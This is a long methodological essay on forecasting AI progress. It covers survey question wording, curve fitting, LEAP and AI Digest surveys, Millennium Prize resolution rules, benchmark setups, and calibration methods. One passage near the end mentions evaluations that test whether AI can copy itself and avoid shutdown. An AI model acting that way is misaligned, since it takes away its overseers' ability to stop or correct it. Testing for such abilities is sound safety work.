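
| Question | Median answer, every task (HLMI) | Median answer, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
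| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Taking medians over different people can't produce this gap. Someone with consistent beliefs gives at least a 50% chance within 20 years exactly when the date they give for a 50% chance is at most 20 years away. At least half of the people asked for a number of years answered 20 or less. If the people asked for a probability had the same beliefs, at least half of them would have given 50% or more for within 20 years, but their median was 30%.

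The gap is similar for a single occupation. When asked for the chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Among those who gave years, about 85% thought the chance would reach 50% by 2043. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found that the question's form affected every prediction the survey asked for. Respondents who gave probabilities implied later dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. For 2024, Portfolio gives only a combined date for HLMI, 2042.

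One possible reason is that asking for a year suggests that the event will happen. Someone who thinks it may never happen can answer 0% to the fixed-years questions, but has no natural answer when asked when the chance will reach 90%. Some respondents wrote such huge numbers that the mean answer for HLMI was about 457,000 years. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Even people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive can usually name a date for a 10% chance, yet the median respondent put that date five years away in one form and ten in the other.

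Forecasters may also take the years in the question as a hint about which dates are reasonable. If so, people who see "10, 20 and 40 years" should give later dates than people who see "2, 5 and 10 years". Organisers could test this by varying the years at random.

The form of the question matters most when people compare surveys. In 2023, the two forms gave answers 17 years apart, which is more than the 13 years by which the combined date for HLMI moved between 2022 and 2023. A survey that used one form in 2022 and the other in 2023 could have doubled the change or reversed it. The change was real, though, because even the later 2023 estimate, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

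Asking about occupations instead of tasks has a much larger effect. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks. By the 2024 survey, the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon. Adamczewski found seven articles that cited either result, and six of them gave only the earlier date.

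The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If a field covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version of the paper that this extrapolation gives a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI but far from the 93 years for automating every occupation.

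### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gives only three points on the curve, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them. This is a curve for waiting times that starts at zero and has a long tail:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)] ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

Here k sets the shape, θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and Γ is the gamma function, which makes the total probability equal 1. Suppose one person gave the median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 years closely matches these answers, reaching the same three probabilities at about 5, 20 and 53 years.

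With only two adjustable numbers, a gamma curve can't match every set of three answers. AI Impacts chooses the curve that minimises the sum of squared errors in probability:

Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability and p̂ᵢ is the curve's. Adamczewski points out that this treats an error of 5 points near 99% as no worse than one near 50%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. It had turned a one-in-ten chance of a longer wait into about one in 5,000.

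Adamczewski refitted the answers with a heavier penalty for such errors, and then with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones have little effect in a sample this large.

The method of combining individual curves matters more. AI Impacts takes the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski prefers the median, but has very little confidence that it is the better choice. If three people give 0%, 10% and 95% for a certain year, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The median produces a more confident forecast, with lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for late years. The choice has little effect on the 50% date, so it matters mainly for questions about the next decade or the end of the century.

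Adamczewski combines tasks and occupations with equal weight and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of a single 50% date, because one date hides how unsure the experts are.

### Was either form closer for milestones AI has reached?

The clearest cases are in mathematics, where forecasts from both question forms were probably far too late. In a 2023 survey, the combined forecast was that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, in May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*.

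The combined forecast for solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was 27 years. Todd cites a median of 2054 from the December 2024 survey, about four years later than that forecast, although the date for HLMI had moved five years earlier. OpenAI solved one of these problems in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how, on 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of these problems.

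The results that Grace and colleagues display for these tasks combine both forms. If the form had the same proportional effect as it did on HLMI, the forecasts would have been:

| Milestone | From people giving years | From people giving probabilities | Actual time after the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 16 years | 31 years | Under 3 years |
| Major open problem | 19 years | 38 years | About 3 years |

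On this assumption, asking for years gave answers closer to the actual dates, but the difference between the two forms was small compared with the error they shared. The result is also weak evidence that asking for years is more accurate in general, because the milestones AI has already reached are the ones that came early, which favours whichever form gives earlier dates. If some of the other tasks take 30 years, asking for probabilities may prove more accurate for those.

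The form of the question can also change how accurate the same belief looks afterwards. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. As a yes/no forecast, this earns a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than a 50% answer would earn. But someone who gives 60% by 2040 might have a median date of about 2037, which would be wrong by more than ten years. The yes/no score doesn't penalize expecting the event late in the period.

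### A consistency check on the 2026 panel

In its eighth survey, LEAP asked the same people what METR's 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, would be at the end of 2026, and on what date a model would manage eight-hour tasks.

The answers can be compared by calculating a doubling time. If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ over a period T, the doubling time is

d = T / log₂(h₂ / h₁)

For the experts, h₂ was 3.4 hours, so T is 8.4 months and d is 7.1 months. Growing from 3.4 hours to 8 hours takes another 1.23 doublings, or about nine months, which gives September 2027.

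| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Eight hours at the same pace | Stated median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | December 2027 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' answers may be nearly consistent. If their median date was early in 2028, it was only about four months later than the calculation suggests. The experts' date is at least two years later than the calculation suggests, and the public's is at least nine years later.

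Some panelists must have expected growth to slow down after 2026, unless the panel was split almost exactly between people who expected fast growth and people who expected slow growth. Someone who expected steady growth from 1.5 hours to eight hours in mid-2030 would have predicted only about two hours for the end of 2026. The mismatch can't be explained just by the median for each question coming from a different person. If every panelist had expected steady doubling from 1.5 hours, those who expected faster doubling would have given both longer horizons and earlier dates, so the same person would have been in the middle on both questions and the medians would have agreed.

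That could be a sincere forecast. Panelists may have thought that the recent pace depended on spending that companies could not keep increasing, or that longer tasks would be harder in new ways. The wording may also have contributed. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the date question as being about tasks that take eight hours or more. A model with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours would succeed less than 80% of the time on longer tasks, so a panelist who read the question literally would give a later date.

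If the form of the question affected the answers, the effect was the opposite of that in the AI Impacts survey, where people who gave dates expected faster progress. The two comparisons are not equivalent, because LEAP's set date was only eight months away and the date question was about a much larger achievement. A proper test would randomly assign half of the panel to forecast the time horizon at the end of 2028 and the other half to forecast the date when it will reach eight hours. Until someone does this, there is no general rule that asking for a date makes forecasts too early or too late.

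LEAP asked about AGI in two parts. Panelists first gave the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year this would happen, supposing it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. This format avoids forcing people to name a year for something they think may never happen, but 2050 is easy to misread as the year by which the overall chance is 50%. The overall chance by 2050 is only 40% (80% of 50%). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065, or about 2057. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

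### How far ahead should a question look?

Short-range questions resolve quickly, but most do not test whether a forecaster can anticipate a jump. If important new methods arrive once every two years on average, the chance of one arriving in any six-month period is only 22%. A forecaster who ignores new methods would do well on nearly four out of five six-month questions, and could build an excellent record before their first large error.

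Long-range questions include the jumps, but scores may near the benchmark's maximum before the questions resolve. The FrontierMath record is already 94%, for example, so the answer to LEAP's question about the end of 2030 must be between 94% and 100%. That answer can still show that low forecasts were wrong, but it can hardly distinguish forecasters who expected 95% from those who expected 99%, even if they disagreed strongly about how capable AI would be by 2030.

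Answers about distant events can also be unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for the 32 narrow tasks in both AI Impacts surveys moved one year earlier, while the date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, but it is hard to see how one year's news could justify moving one forecast so much and the others so little.

Fixed-date questions are easier to score fairly because they resolve on a known day, whether progress is fast or slow. A fixed-threshold question resolves only when AI reaches the threshold, so scoring these questions as they resolve favours people who gave early dates. Asking for benchmark scores at several dates, as LEAP did for FrontierMath, gives an early result and still covers the longer range.

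### Does the answer format matter too?

Years have no upper limit, so a few extreme answers can distort the mean. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public to guess how the public would answer questions about when AI will have subjective experience. Their guesses had a median of 2050 and a mean of 2118 when given as years, but a median of 40% and a mean of 44% when given as probabilities. Surveys that ask for years should therefore report medians, because a single answer of "10,000 years" could noticeably change the mean.

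The range of an answer box can cause the opposite problem. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which also requires a peer-reviewed publication, puts every date before 2030 into one group. At one point, its 17 forecasters gave that group a 26.5% probability, and their median date was December 2035. Someone who expected a solution in 2026 and someone who expected one in 2029 would have had to enter the same forecast.

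A list of scenarios also limits what people can express. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticises a LEAP question that offered three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could only choose that scenario. Panelists also had to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is not the same as giving its probability. An answer of 30% could mean that the panelist was sure 30% of the panel would choose that scenario, or that they saw a 30% chance of everyone choosing it.

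The largest known format effect is on very small probabilities. Bouchard describes an experiment that asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. Another version first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer as "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. This version both changed the answer format and added examples, so the experiment does not show which caused the drop.

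AI Impacts doubts that the effect applies to its own surveys, where the median researcher has given at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would be more likely to write 0% or 1% than 5%. If 5% were a careless way of saying "very unlikely", more thought should have lowered the answers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher ones. AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

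For AI milestones, the choice of format could have a large effect on scores. Suppose people gave 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other, and the event happened. The Brier scores would be 0.90 and 1.00, but the logarithmic penalties would be 3.0 and 16.5. The "1 in X" format makes sense when forecasters need to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, but few benchmark questions require that. Even the superforecasters' low forecast for Olympiad gold was about 1 in 43.

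## How should a question be worded so that it measures the capability it names?

Forecasters predict how a question will resolve, which can differ from what AI will be able to do. LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems shows how large the difference can be. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. In mid-2025 LEAP's panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

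### What the Millennium Prize question measured

LEAP counts a Millennium Prize problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) requires the solution to appear first in a refereed journal or similar outlet. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the result. After that, the institute can appoint a committee to examine the solution or decide not to consider it further. The institute recognised the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems solved before 2026, seven years after its publication.

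The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because the two-year wait meant that a solution had to be in print by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that the chances were 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030. Mayland's 2030 figure was higher mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems.

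OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September 2026, roughly on that schedule, although it came from a different company. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The answer for 2027 will almost certainly still be no. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and described the evaluation process as deliberately unhurried. On 4 December, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that its rules date from a time when computer checking of proofs was much less developed, but defended their principles and the slow pace.

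Mayland's 2% was therefore an excellent forecast of how the question would resolve, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about when AI would solve a problem. Someone certain that AI would do so in 2026 should also have answered about 2%. A forecaster who overlooked the two-year rule and answered 60% would have had a better idea of what AI was about to do, but would have a Brier score of 0.36, compared with Mayland's 0.0004.

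The forecasts for 2030 are harder to interpret, because they combine the chance of a published solution by the end of 2028 with the chance that the Clay institute then recognises it in time. Two invented forecasters can reach the panel's 20% from opposite beliefs:

| | Solution in print by the end of 2028 | Recognition by the end of 2030, if so | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about AI | 80% | 25% | 20% |
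| Optimistic about the committee | 25% | 80% | 20% |

Both will get the same score whatever happens. Mayland thought the fine print might explain why the panel's forecasts were so low, but the answers alone can't confirm this. The waiting period matters less for 2040, since AI would still have until the end of 2038, so the panel's 60% for 2040 is a better guide to what panelists thought AI could do.

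By early December 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute did not appear to have announced how it would resolve the question, and the decision may be difficult. The question also counts substantial help from AI, if five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The specialists might disagree about originality, because two mathematicians who had worked on Navier–Stokes for about a year allege that OpenAI heard of their work and rushed to publish first, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI will not claim the prize. The Clay institute doesn't require anyone to apply, but a company that doesn't want the prize has less reason to seek journal publication, and the two years start only on publication.

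Whether a proof counts could depend on the question's criteria. The Metaculus question requires a peer-reviewed publication but not the Clay institute's approval. It also requires the AI to be "operating independently", so human help could disqualify the proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

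LEAP could have avoided most of these problems by asking separately when a proof checker will accept a complete AI-produced proof and when the Clay institute will recognise a solution. For the first question, named mathematicians would need to confirm that the computer version matches the official problem, because a problem can have several versions. MathWorld explains that OpenAI's proof uses a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official description allows but a forecaster might not have had in mind.

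### Tools and test setups

Some questions about MATH left open whether a model could use a calculator. Soon after the June 2023 deadline in Steinhardt's contest, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%, almost 15 points above the record that had counted in June. A reader who checked the Metaculus question found nothing in its text to exclude such a score. One of MATH's creators replied that a comment from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, but conceded that some questions may have omitted the restriction.

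The restriction matters because some of the problems come from a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A short program can often try every possibility, so without the restriction the score would partly measure whether a model can write that program. The same person did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of the original exams allow them.

Either rule can make a good question. A forecaster interested in what AI can do for an engineer would probably want to allow code, while someone studying how well models reason might not. But the rule has to be in the question itself, because forecasters can't be expected to find it in a comment.

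The software around a model can change its score on the same tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and, in November 2026, 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The difference of about 30 points is larger than any of the median forecast's errors on AI Digest's benchmarks for 2025. A question asking whether any model would reach 90% by the end of November would have resolved yes only if it allowed the adapted setup.

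The setup determines which company is ahead. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%, but Astra scores 100% on an adapted setup. A standard setup is fairer for comparing models, while an adapted one better shows what a model can do when its developer has worked to get the most out of it. A question about the "best score" should specify which setup counts, or ask for the best score on each.

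### Baselines that are out of date

Organisers usually give forecasters the current score as a starting point. In AI Digest's survey, the starting figures for Cybench and revenue were out of date, and the one for SWE-bench Verified changed while the survey was open. According to Epoch AI, the survey first gave a score of 55%, from an Amazon coding agent, and AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks later. By then o3 had scored 71.7%.

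As a result, the same answer could imply different amounts of progress. A forecast of 88% meant a gain of 33 points to someone who started from 55%, but 16 points to someone who started from 71.7%. Some respondents' written explanations show that they used the lower figure. Epoch AI points out that this should have lowered the forecasts, yet the median was still too high.

A baseline can also be current but measure the wrong thing. In LEAP's question about driverless taxis, the baseline of 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024 covered only Waymo, while the answer will include Tesla and any other company with qualifying vehicles. Mayland routinely checks for such differences before forecasting, and also considered whether the industry might redefine the required level of automation. Most respondents have less time for these checks, so organisers should do them.

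Each baseline should have a date and a source, and should come from the same kind of measurement as the final answer. If a new record appears while the survey is open, organisers can add it and note which version each forecaster saw, so that they can separately analyse forecasts made before and after the update.

### When the measure changes or disappears

AI Digest asked respondents how likely OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion was to rise from medium to high, and the median answer was 40%. Nobody could score that forecast, because OpenAI stopped rating persuasion. The ratings had looked like a convenient source, since OpenAI published them and had defined each level in 2023.

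AI Digest could have copied OpenAI's definition of "high" into the question and named a few outside experts to apply it if OpenAI stopped doing so. The experts would have had less access to the models, so their judgement would have been less authoritative than OpenAI's rating, but it would have been enough to resolve the question.

Cancelling a question is simpler, but it can bias the results. Researchers often retire a benchmark because models have nearly solved it. If organisers cancel questions whenever this happens, they will throw out cases of fast progress and keep cases of slow progress.

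A benchmark can also change while it remains in use. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham notes that an update to OSWorld in July 2025 changed most of its tasks, and that about a tenth of the tasks depend on live data from the web. The OSWorld scores of 24.5% at the start of AI Digest's survey and 72.6% at the end are therefore from partly different tests.

For RE-Bench, the problem was missing results. The final score of 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1, came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. An average of 0.8 on the other two would have made its overall score 1.04, slightly below the forecast, while an average of 1.4 would have made it 1.21, somewhat above. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them. The forecast's apparent accuracy may therefore have depended partly on which tests people chose to run.

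### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

Some capabilities are too broad for any benchmark. LEAP asked about AI progress in general by using its three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though slowly. In the rapid scenario, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days.

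On average, experts expected that in 2030, 28% of the panel would choose the slow scenario and 23% would choose the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The institute's report initially presented these figures as probabilities, including a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one reader compared this to confusing a candidate's vote share with their chance of winning. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might put the chance of winning at 70% or 90%, but not at 55%.

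An example shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose an expert thinks that 80% of the panel will recognise whichever scenario comes true, and that the rest will split evenly between the other two. If the expert's probability of rapid progress is p, the expected share of votes for it is

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

An answer of 23% then means that p is about 19%. The table repeats the calculation for panels that agree more or less often.

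| Share of the panel expected to recognise the true scenario | Probability of slow progress | Probability of moderate progress | Probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| 80% | 26% | 56% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 72.5% | 7.5% |

The published figures are correct probabilities only in the first row, where everyone on the panel agrees. If experts expected a lot of disagreement, their real probability of rapid progress could have been a third of the reported figure.

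The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so a forecaster does best by giving the average of the shares they consider possible, which is 23% for the expert in the 80% row. If the penalty were the distance from the result, the best answer would be the median, which is 10%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to answering as if the question were simply about the chance of each scenario.

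The researchers asked about the panel's opinion because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Nobody could then objectively score a direct question or pay people for answering it accurately, but a vote gives a definite result. The researchers also argued that predicting other people's views can be useful when someone's own view is fixed. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still sensibly forecast how everyone else will vote.

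Earlier work gives this approach some support. Karger and colleagues recommended reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used, for questions that have no objective answer, or none for decades. They called such measures a "silver standard" and advised treating them warily, as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. In their version, however, one team predicts another team's current median, so forecasters can learn how well they did within days. LEAP's panelists predict a vote five years away, so they can't get feedback that quickly.

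The defence explains why LEAP used a vote, but not why it asked for a percentage of voters. LEAP could have asked for the probability that rapid progress will get more votes than either alternative, which the institute could score as a yes/no question in 2030. It could also have asked, as a separate unscored question, for each panelist's own probability of rapid progress. Comparing the two answers would show whether panelists trusted the rest of the panel to judge correctly.

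Even then, people would have interpreted the scenarios differently. One critic put the chance of AI reaching even the slow scenario by 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000, while others told the researchers that AI had already reached it in 2025. Part of this disagreement is about how capable AI was at the time, so the answers mix people's views of the present with their forecasts.

The institute corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but it is still unclear which question each person thought they were answering. The researchers maintain that the error has little effect on their main findings. That seems fair, because this was one of 18 questions in the report and most of the others concern measurable outcomes.

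### Clean answers or important ones?

LEAP's scenario question is about something many people want to know, but its answer is hard to interpret. Its FrontierMath question is easy to resolve, but a score on mathematics problems provides much less information about how AI will change the world. Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommend using several questions with different strengths instead of looking for a perfect one.

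Their simplest suggestion is to use a cluster of short-term indicators for one long-term outcome. Each indicator should be strongly related to the outcome but only weakly related to the other indicators. Five AI benchmarks would make a poor cluster, since a better model usually scores higher on all five. A benchmark score, a company's revenue and an experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers would probably give more independent information.

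A more demanding method is a conditional tree, in which forecasters estimate a later outcome separately for each possible answer to an earlier question. Karger and colleagues propose a measure of how useful the earlier question is:

evidence ratio = |mean P(X if A) − mean P(X if not A)| / (ε + average SD)

X is the later outcome and A is the earlier event. The average SD measures how much forecasters disagree once they know whether A has happened, and ε is presumably a small number that prevents division by zero. With a good question, forecasts of X differ greatly depending on whether A happens, and forecasters disagree little about each forecast.

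In one of their examples, A is an AI scoring above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, and X is world economic growth of more than 15% a year by 2045. The illustrative probability of X is 45% if AI reaches that score and 10% if it does not. If the forecasters' answers had standard deviations of 20 and 10 points (invented figures), the evidence ratio would be about 2.3. The ratio is zero for a question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, because the probability of X is 15% either way.

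A high ratio shows only that forecasters believe a question is informative, and they can all be wrong. The APPS example also has the problem it is meant to solve, because it labels a score above 70% as AI being "strong at software engineering", a much broader claim than doing well on one set of programming problems. Forecasters who respond to the label may see a stronger link with economic growth than the score justifies.

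Short-term questions that matter to a big disagreement have proved difficult to find. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. They spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' own estimates implied that the answer would narrow a typical gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about progress in many other AI capabilities did not seem to matter much to either side.

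The institute suggests that this is partly unavoidable, because strong disagreements are unlikely to be about a single fact that will soon be known. Several questions together might do better, but the study could not estimate how much better because it did not measure how the answers were related.

Questions also need testing before a survey opens. Mayland warns that with a poorly defined question, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Organisers could ask a few people to apply the draft rules to invented results, such as one from a model released on the last day but tested a month later. If the testers disagree about how the question should resolve, the wording needs revision.

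### Rewriting the RE-Bench question

AI Digest asked for the best RE-Bench score by the end of 2025. To avoid the faults described above, the question could have read like this when the survey opened on 30 November 2024:

> What will be the highest RE-Bench score, averaged over all seven tasks, of any AI system that the public can use by 31 December 2025?

| Point to settle | Rule |
|---|---|
| Score | The evaluator uses the seven tasks as they stood on 30 November 2024. The starting code scores 0 and the expert's reference solution scores 1. A score on fewer than seven tasks does not count. |
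| Baseline | The best score so far is 0.60. METR confirms this figure under the rules below before the survey opens. If a new record appears during the survey, the organisers add it with its date and save which version each respondent saw. |
| Date | The public must have access to the system by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2025. Testing may continue until 31 March 2026. |
| Eligible systems | Any system with free or paid public access counts. A company's internal models do not. |
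| Tools | Systems may write and run code on the hardware provided for each task. They may not use the internet or get help from people. All systems use METR's standard agent software. |
| Budget | Each system gets five attempts at each task, with a limit of eight hours and $500 of model use per attempt. The average of the five attempts counts, not the best one. |
| Evaluator | METR tests one system each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, plus any other eligible system whose developer reports a score above 0.60. Each developer chooses which of its systems to enter. If it does not choose, METR does. |
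| Fallback source | If METR has not published the results by 31 March 2026, Epoch AI runs the same tests by 30 June. If it cannot, three judges named in advance pick the highest published score that meets the rules. The organisers cancel the question only if there is no such score. |
| Retired or faulty benchmark | If METR retires or changes RE-Bench, the evaluator uses a saved copy of the original. If someone finds errors in the tasks, the original scoring still decides the answer, and the evaluator publishes a corrected score beside it. The organisers may not cancel the question because scores are too high. |

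The eight-hour limit matches the time the human experts had. Averaging the attempts prevents a single lucky run from setting the record, and the extra three months for testing allow a model released in December to count.

Testing four systems under these rules would take 140 attempts and could cost up to $70,000 in model use alone, more than twice the prize pool of Hypermind's contest. Limiting each task to two attempts would cut the maximum to $28,000, but luck would then affect the result more.

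## What makes forecasts of AI progress better calibrated?

The best-supported methods are combining many people's forecasts and starting from a measured trend. Most of the evidence for other methods comes from a few related outcomes or a single forecaster. No method has reliably helped forecasters anticipate new approaches to training, and forecasts have been furthest off when these appeared.

### Combining forecasts

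To combine numerical forecasts, an organiser collects them before participants see each other's answers and takes the median at each percentile, so the median of everyone's 25th percentiles becomes the group's 25th percentile. For a yes/no question, the organiser can take the median probability.

In the 2022 tournament this improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but that result covers all subjects, and there is less evidence on AI alone. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had on MATH and MMLU, but this compares the crowd with one person on two questions.

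Combining forecasts helps because forecasters make different mistakes. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project finished tenth of 413 in AI Digest's survey for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, Vollmer's worst question relative to other forecasters was SWE-bench Verified, while two highly ranked colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worst on RE-Bench.

Mistakes that everyone makes do not cancel. If each person's error has standard deviation σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of n forecasts has standard deviation

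σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each forecast has a typical error (σ) of 15 percentage points, and the correlation between forecasters' errors (ρ) is 0.5 (invented figures). Averaging ten forecasts reduces the typical error to 11.1 points, but averaging 400 only reduces it to 10.6. Because averaging doesn't remove the errors forecasters share, a crowd of 60 or 70 people could miss the first MATH result by 38 points. Adding people who reason differently helps more than adding people who read the same news.

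Discussion may also help. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites randomised experiments in which teams of forecasters consistently did better than individuals, but those experiments were mostly about geopolitics.

### Starting from a trend

A forecaster first chooses a scale on which past growth has been steady, such as logits for a percentage score or the logarithm of a time horizon. The forecaster then measures the rate of growth and extends it to the question's date. Any adjustment comes last and needs a stated reason and a number, so that the forecaster can check it later.

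Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, followed roughly this order, although he worked in percentage points. By his calculation, the MATH record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would have taken it to 85% by June 2023. Scores on other benchmarks had often slowed after an early jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace and forecast 71%. For MMLU he expected 75% of the past pace, or another 10.8 points. He added this to the 74.2% that existing models could reach in combination and forecast 85%. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

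The adjustment would still have been needed with logits. A straight line in logits gives about 85% for MMLU, after allowing for the 25% a model can score by guessing, but 88% for MATH. Most of the rise in the MATH record had come from Minerva alone, and a single jump is a poor guide to the usual pace.

The evidence for trend extrapolation is moderate. On FrontierMath for 2025, trend lines were closer to the actual result than the LEAP panel's median forecast, and an extrapolation of the Epoch Capabilities Index was close in 2026. Participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat trend extrapolation, though most of those questions were not about AI.

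### Adding up possible improvements

Steinhardt's research group also listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated how much each would add. For example, when the middle-sized Minerva model tried each problem 256 times, it produced at least one correct, properly reasoned answer for at least 68% of problems. Its majority-vote score was 25 percentage points lower, so a better way of choosing among its answers could raise the score by up to that much.

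From this list, Steinhardt estimated a median gain of 21 points if Google or another large organisation tried to raise the score. To estimate the chance of no significant progress, he counted six language models that had set broad records since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For work aimed at mathematics, which he put at 1.1 papers a year, the chance of none is 33%. Multiplying these chances gives 6%, but he settled on 12% because the two kinds of progress are probably related and a new model's developer might not test it on MATH.

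A year later he compared the list with his best guess at where the gains had come from:

| Source of improvement | Expected gain (points) | Estimated actual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among a model's answers | 8, perhaps 25 | 0 (about 10 in a result the rules excluded) |
| More mathematical training data | About 5 | −1 |
| Better-trained model | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | 8 |
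| Larger model | About 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |

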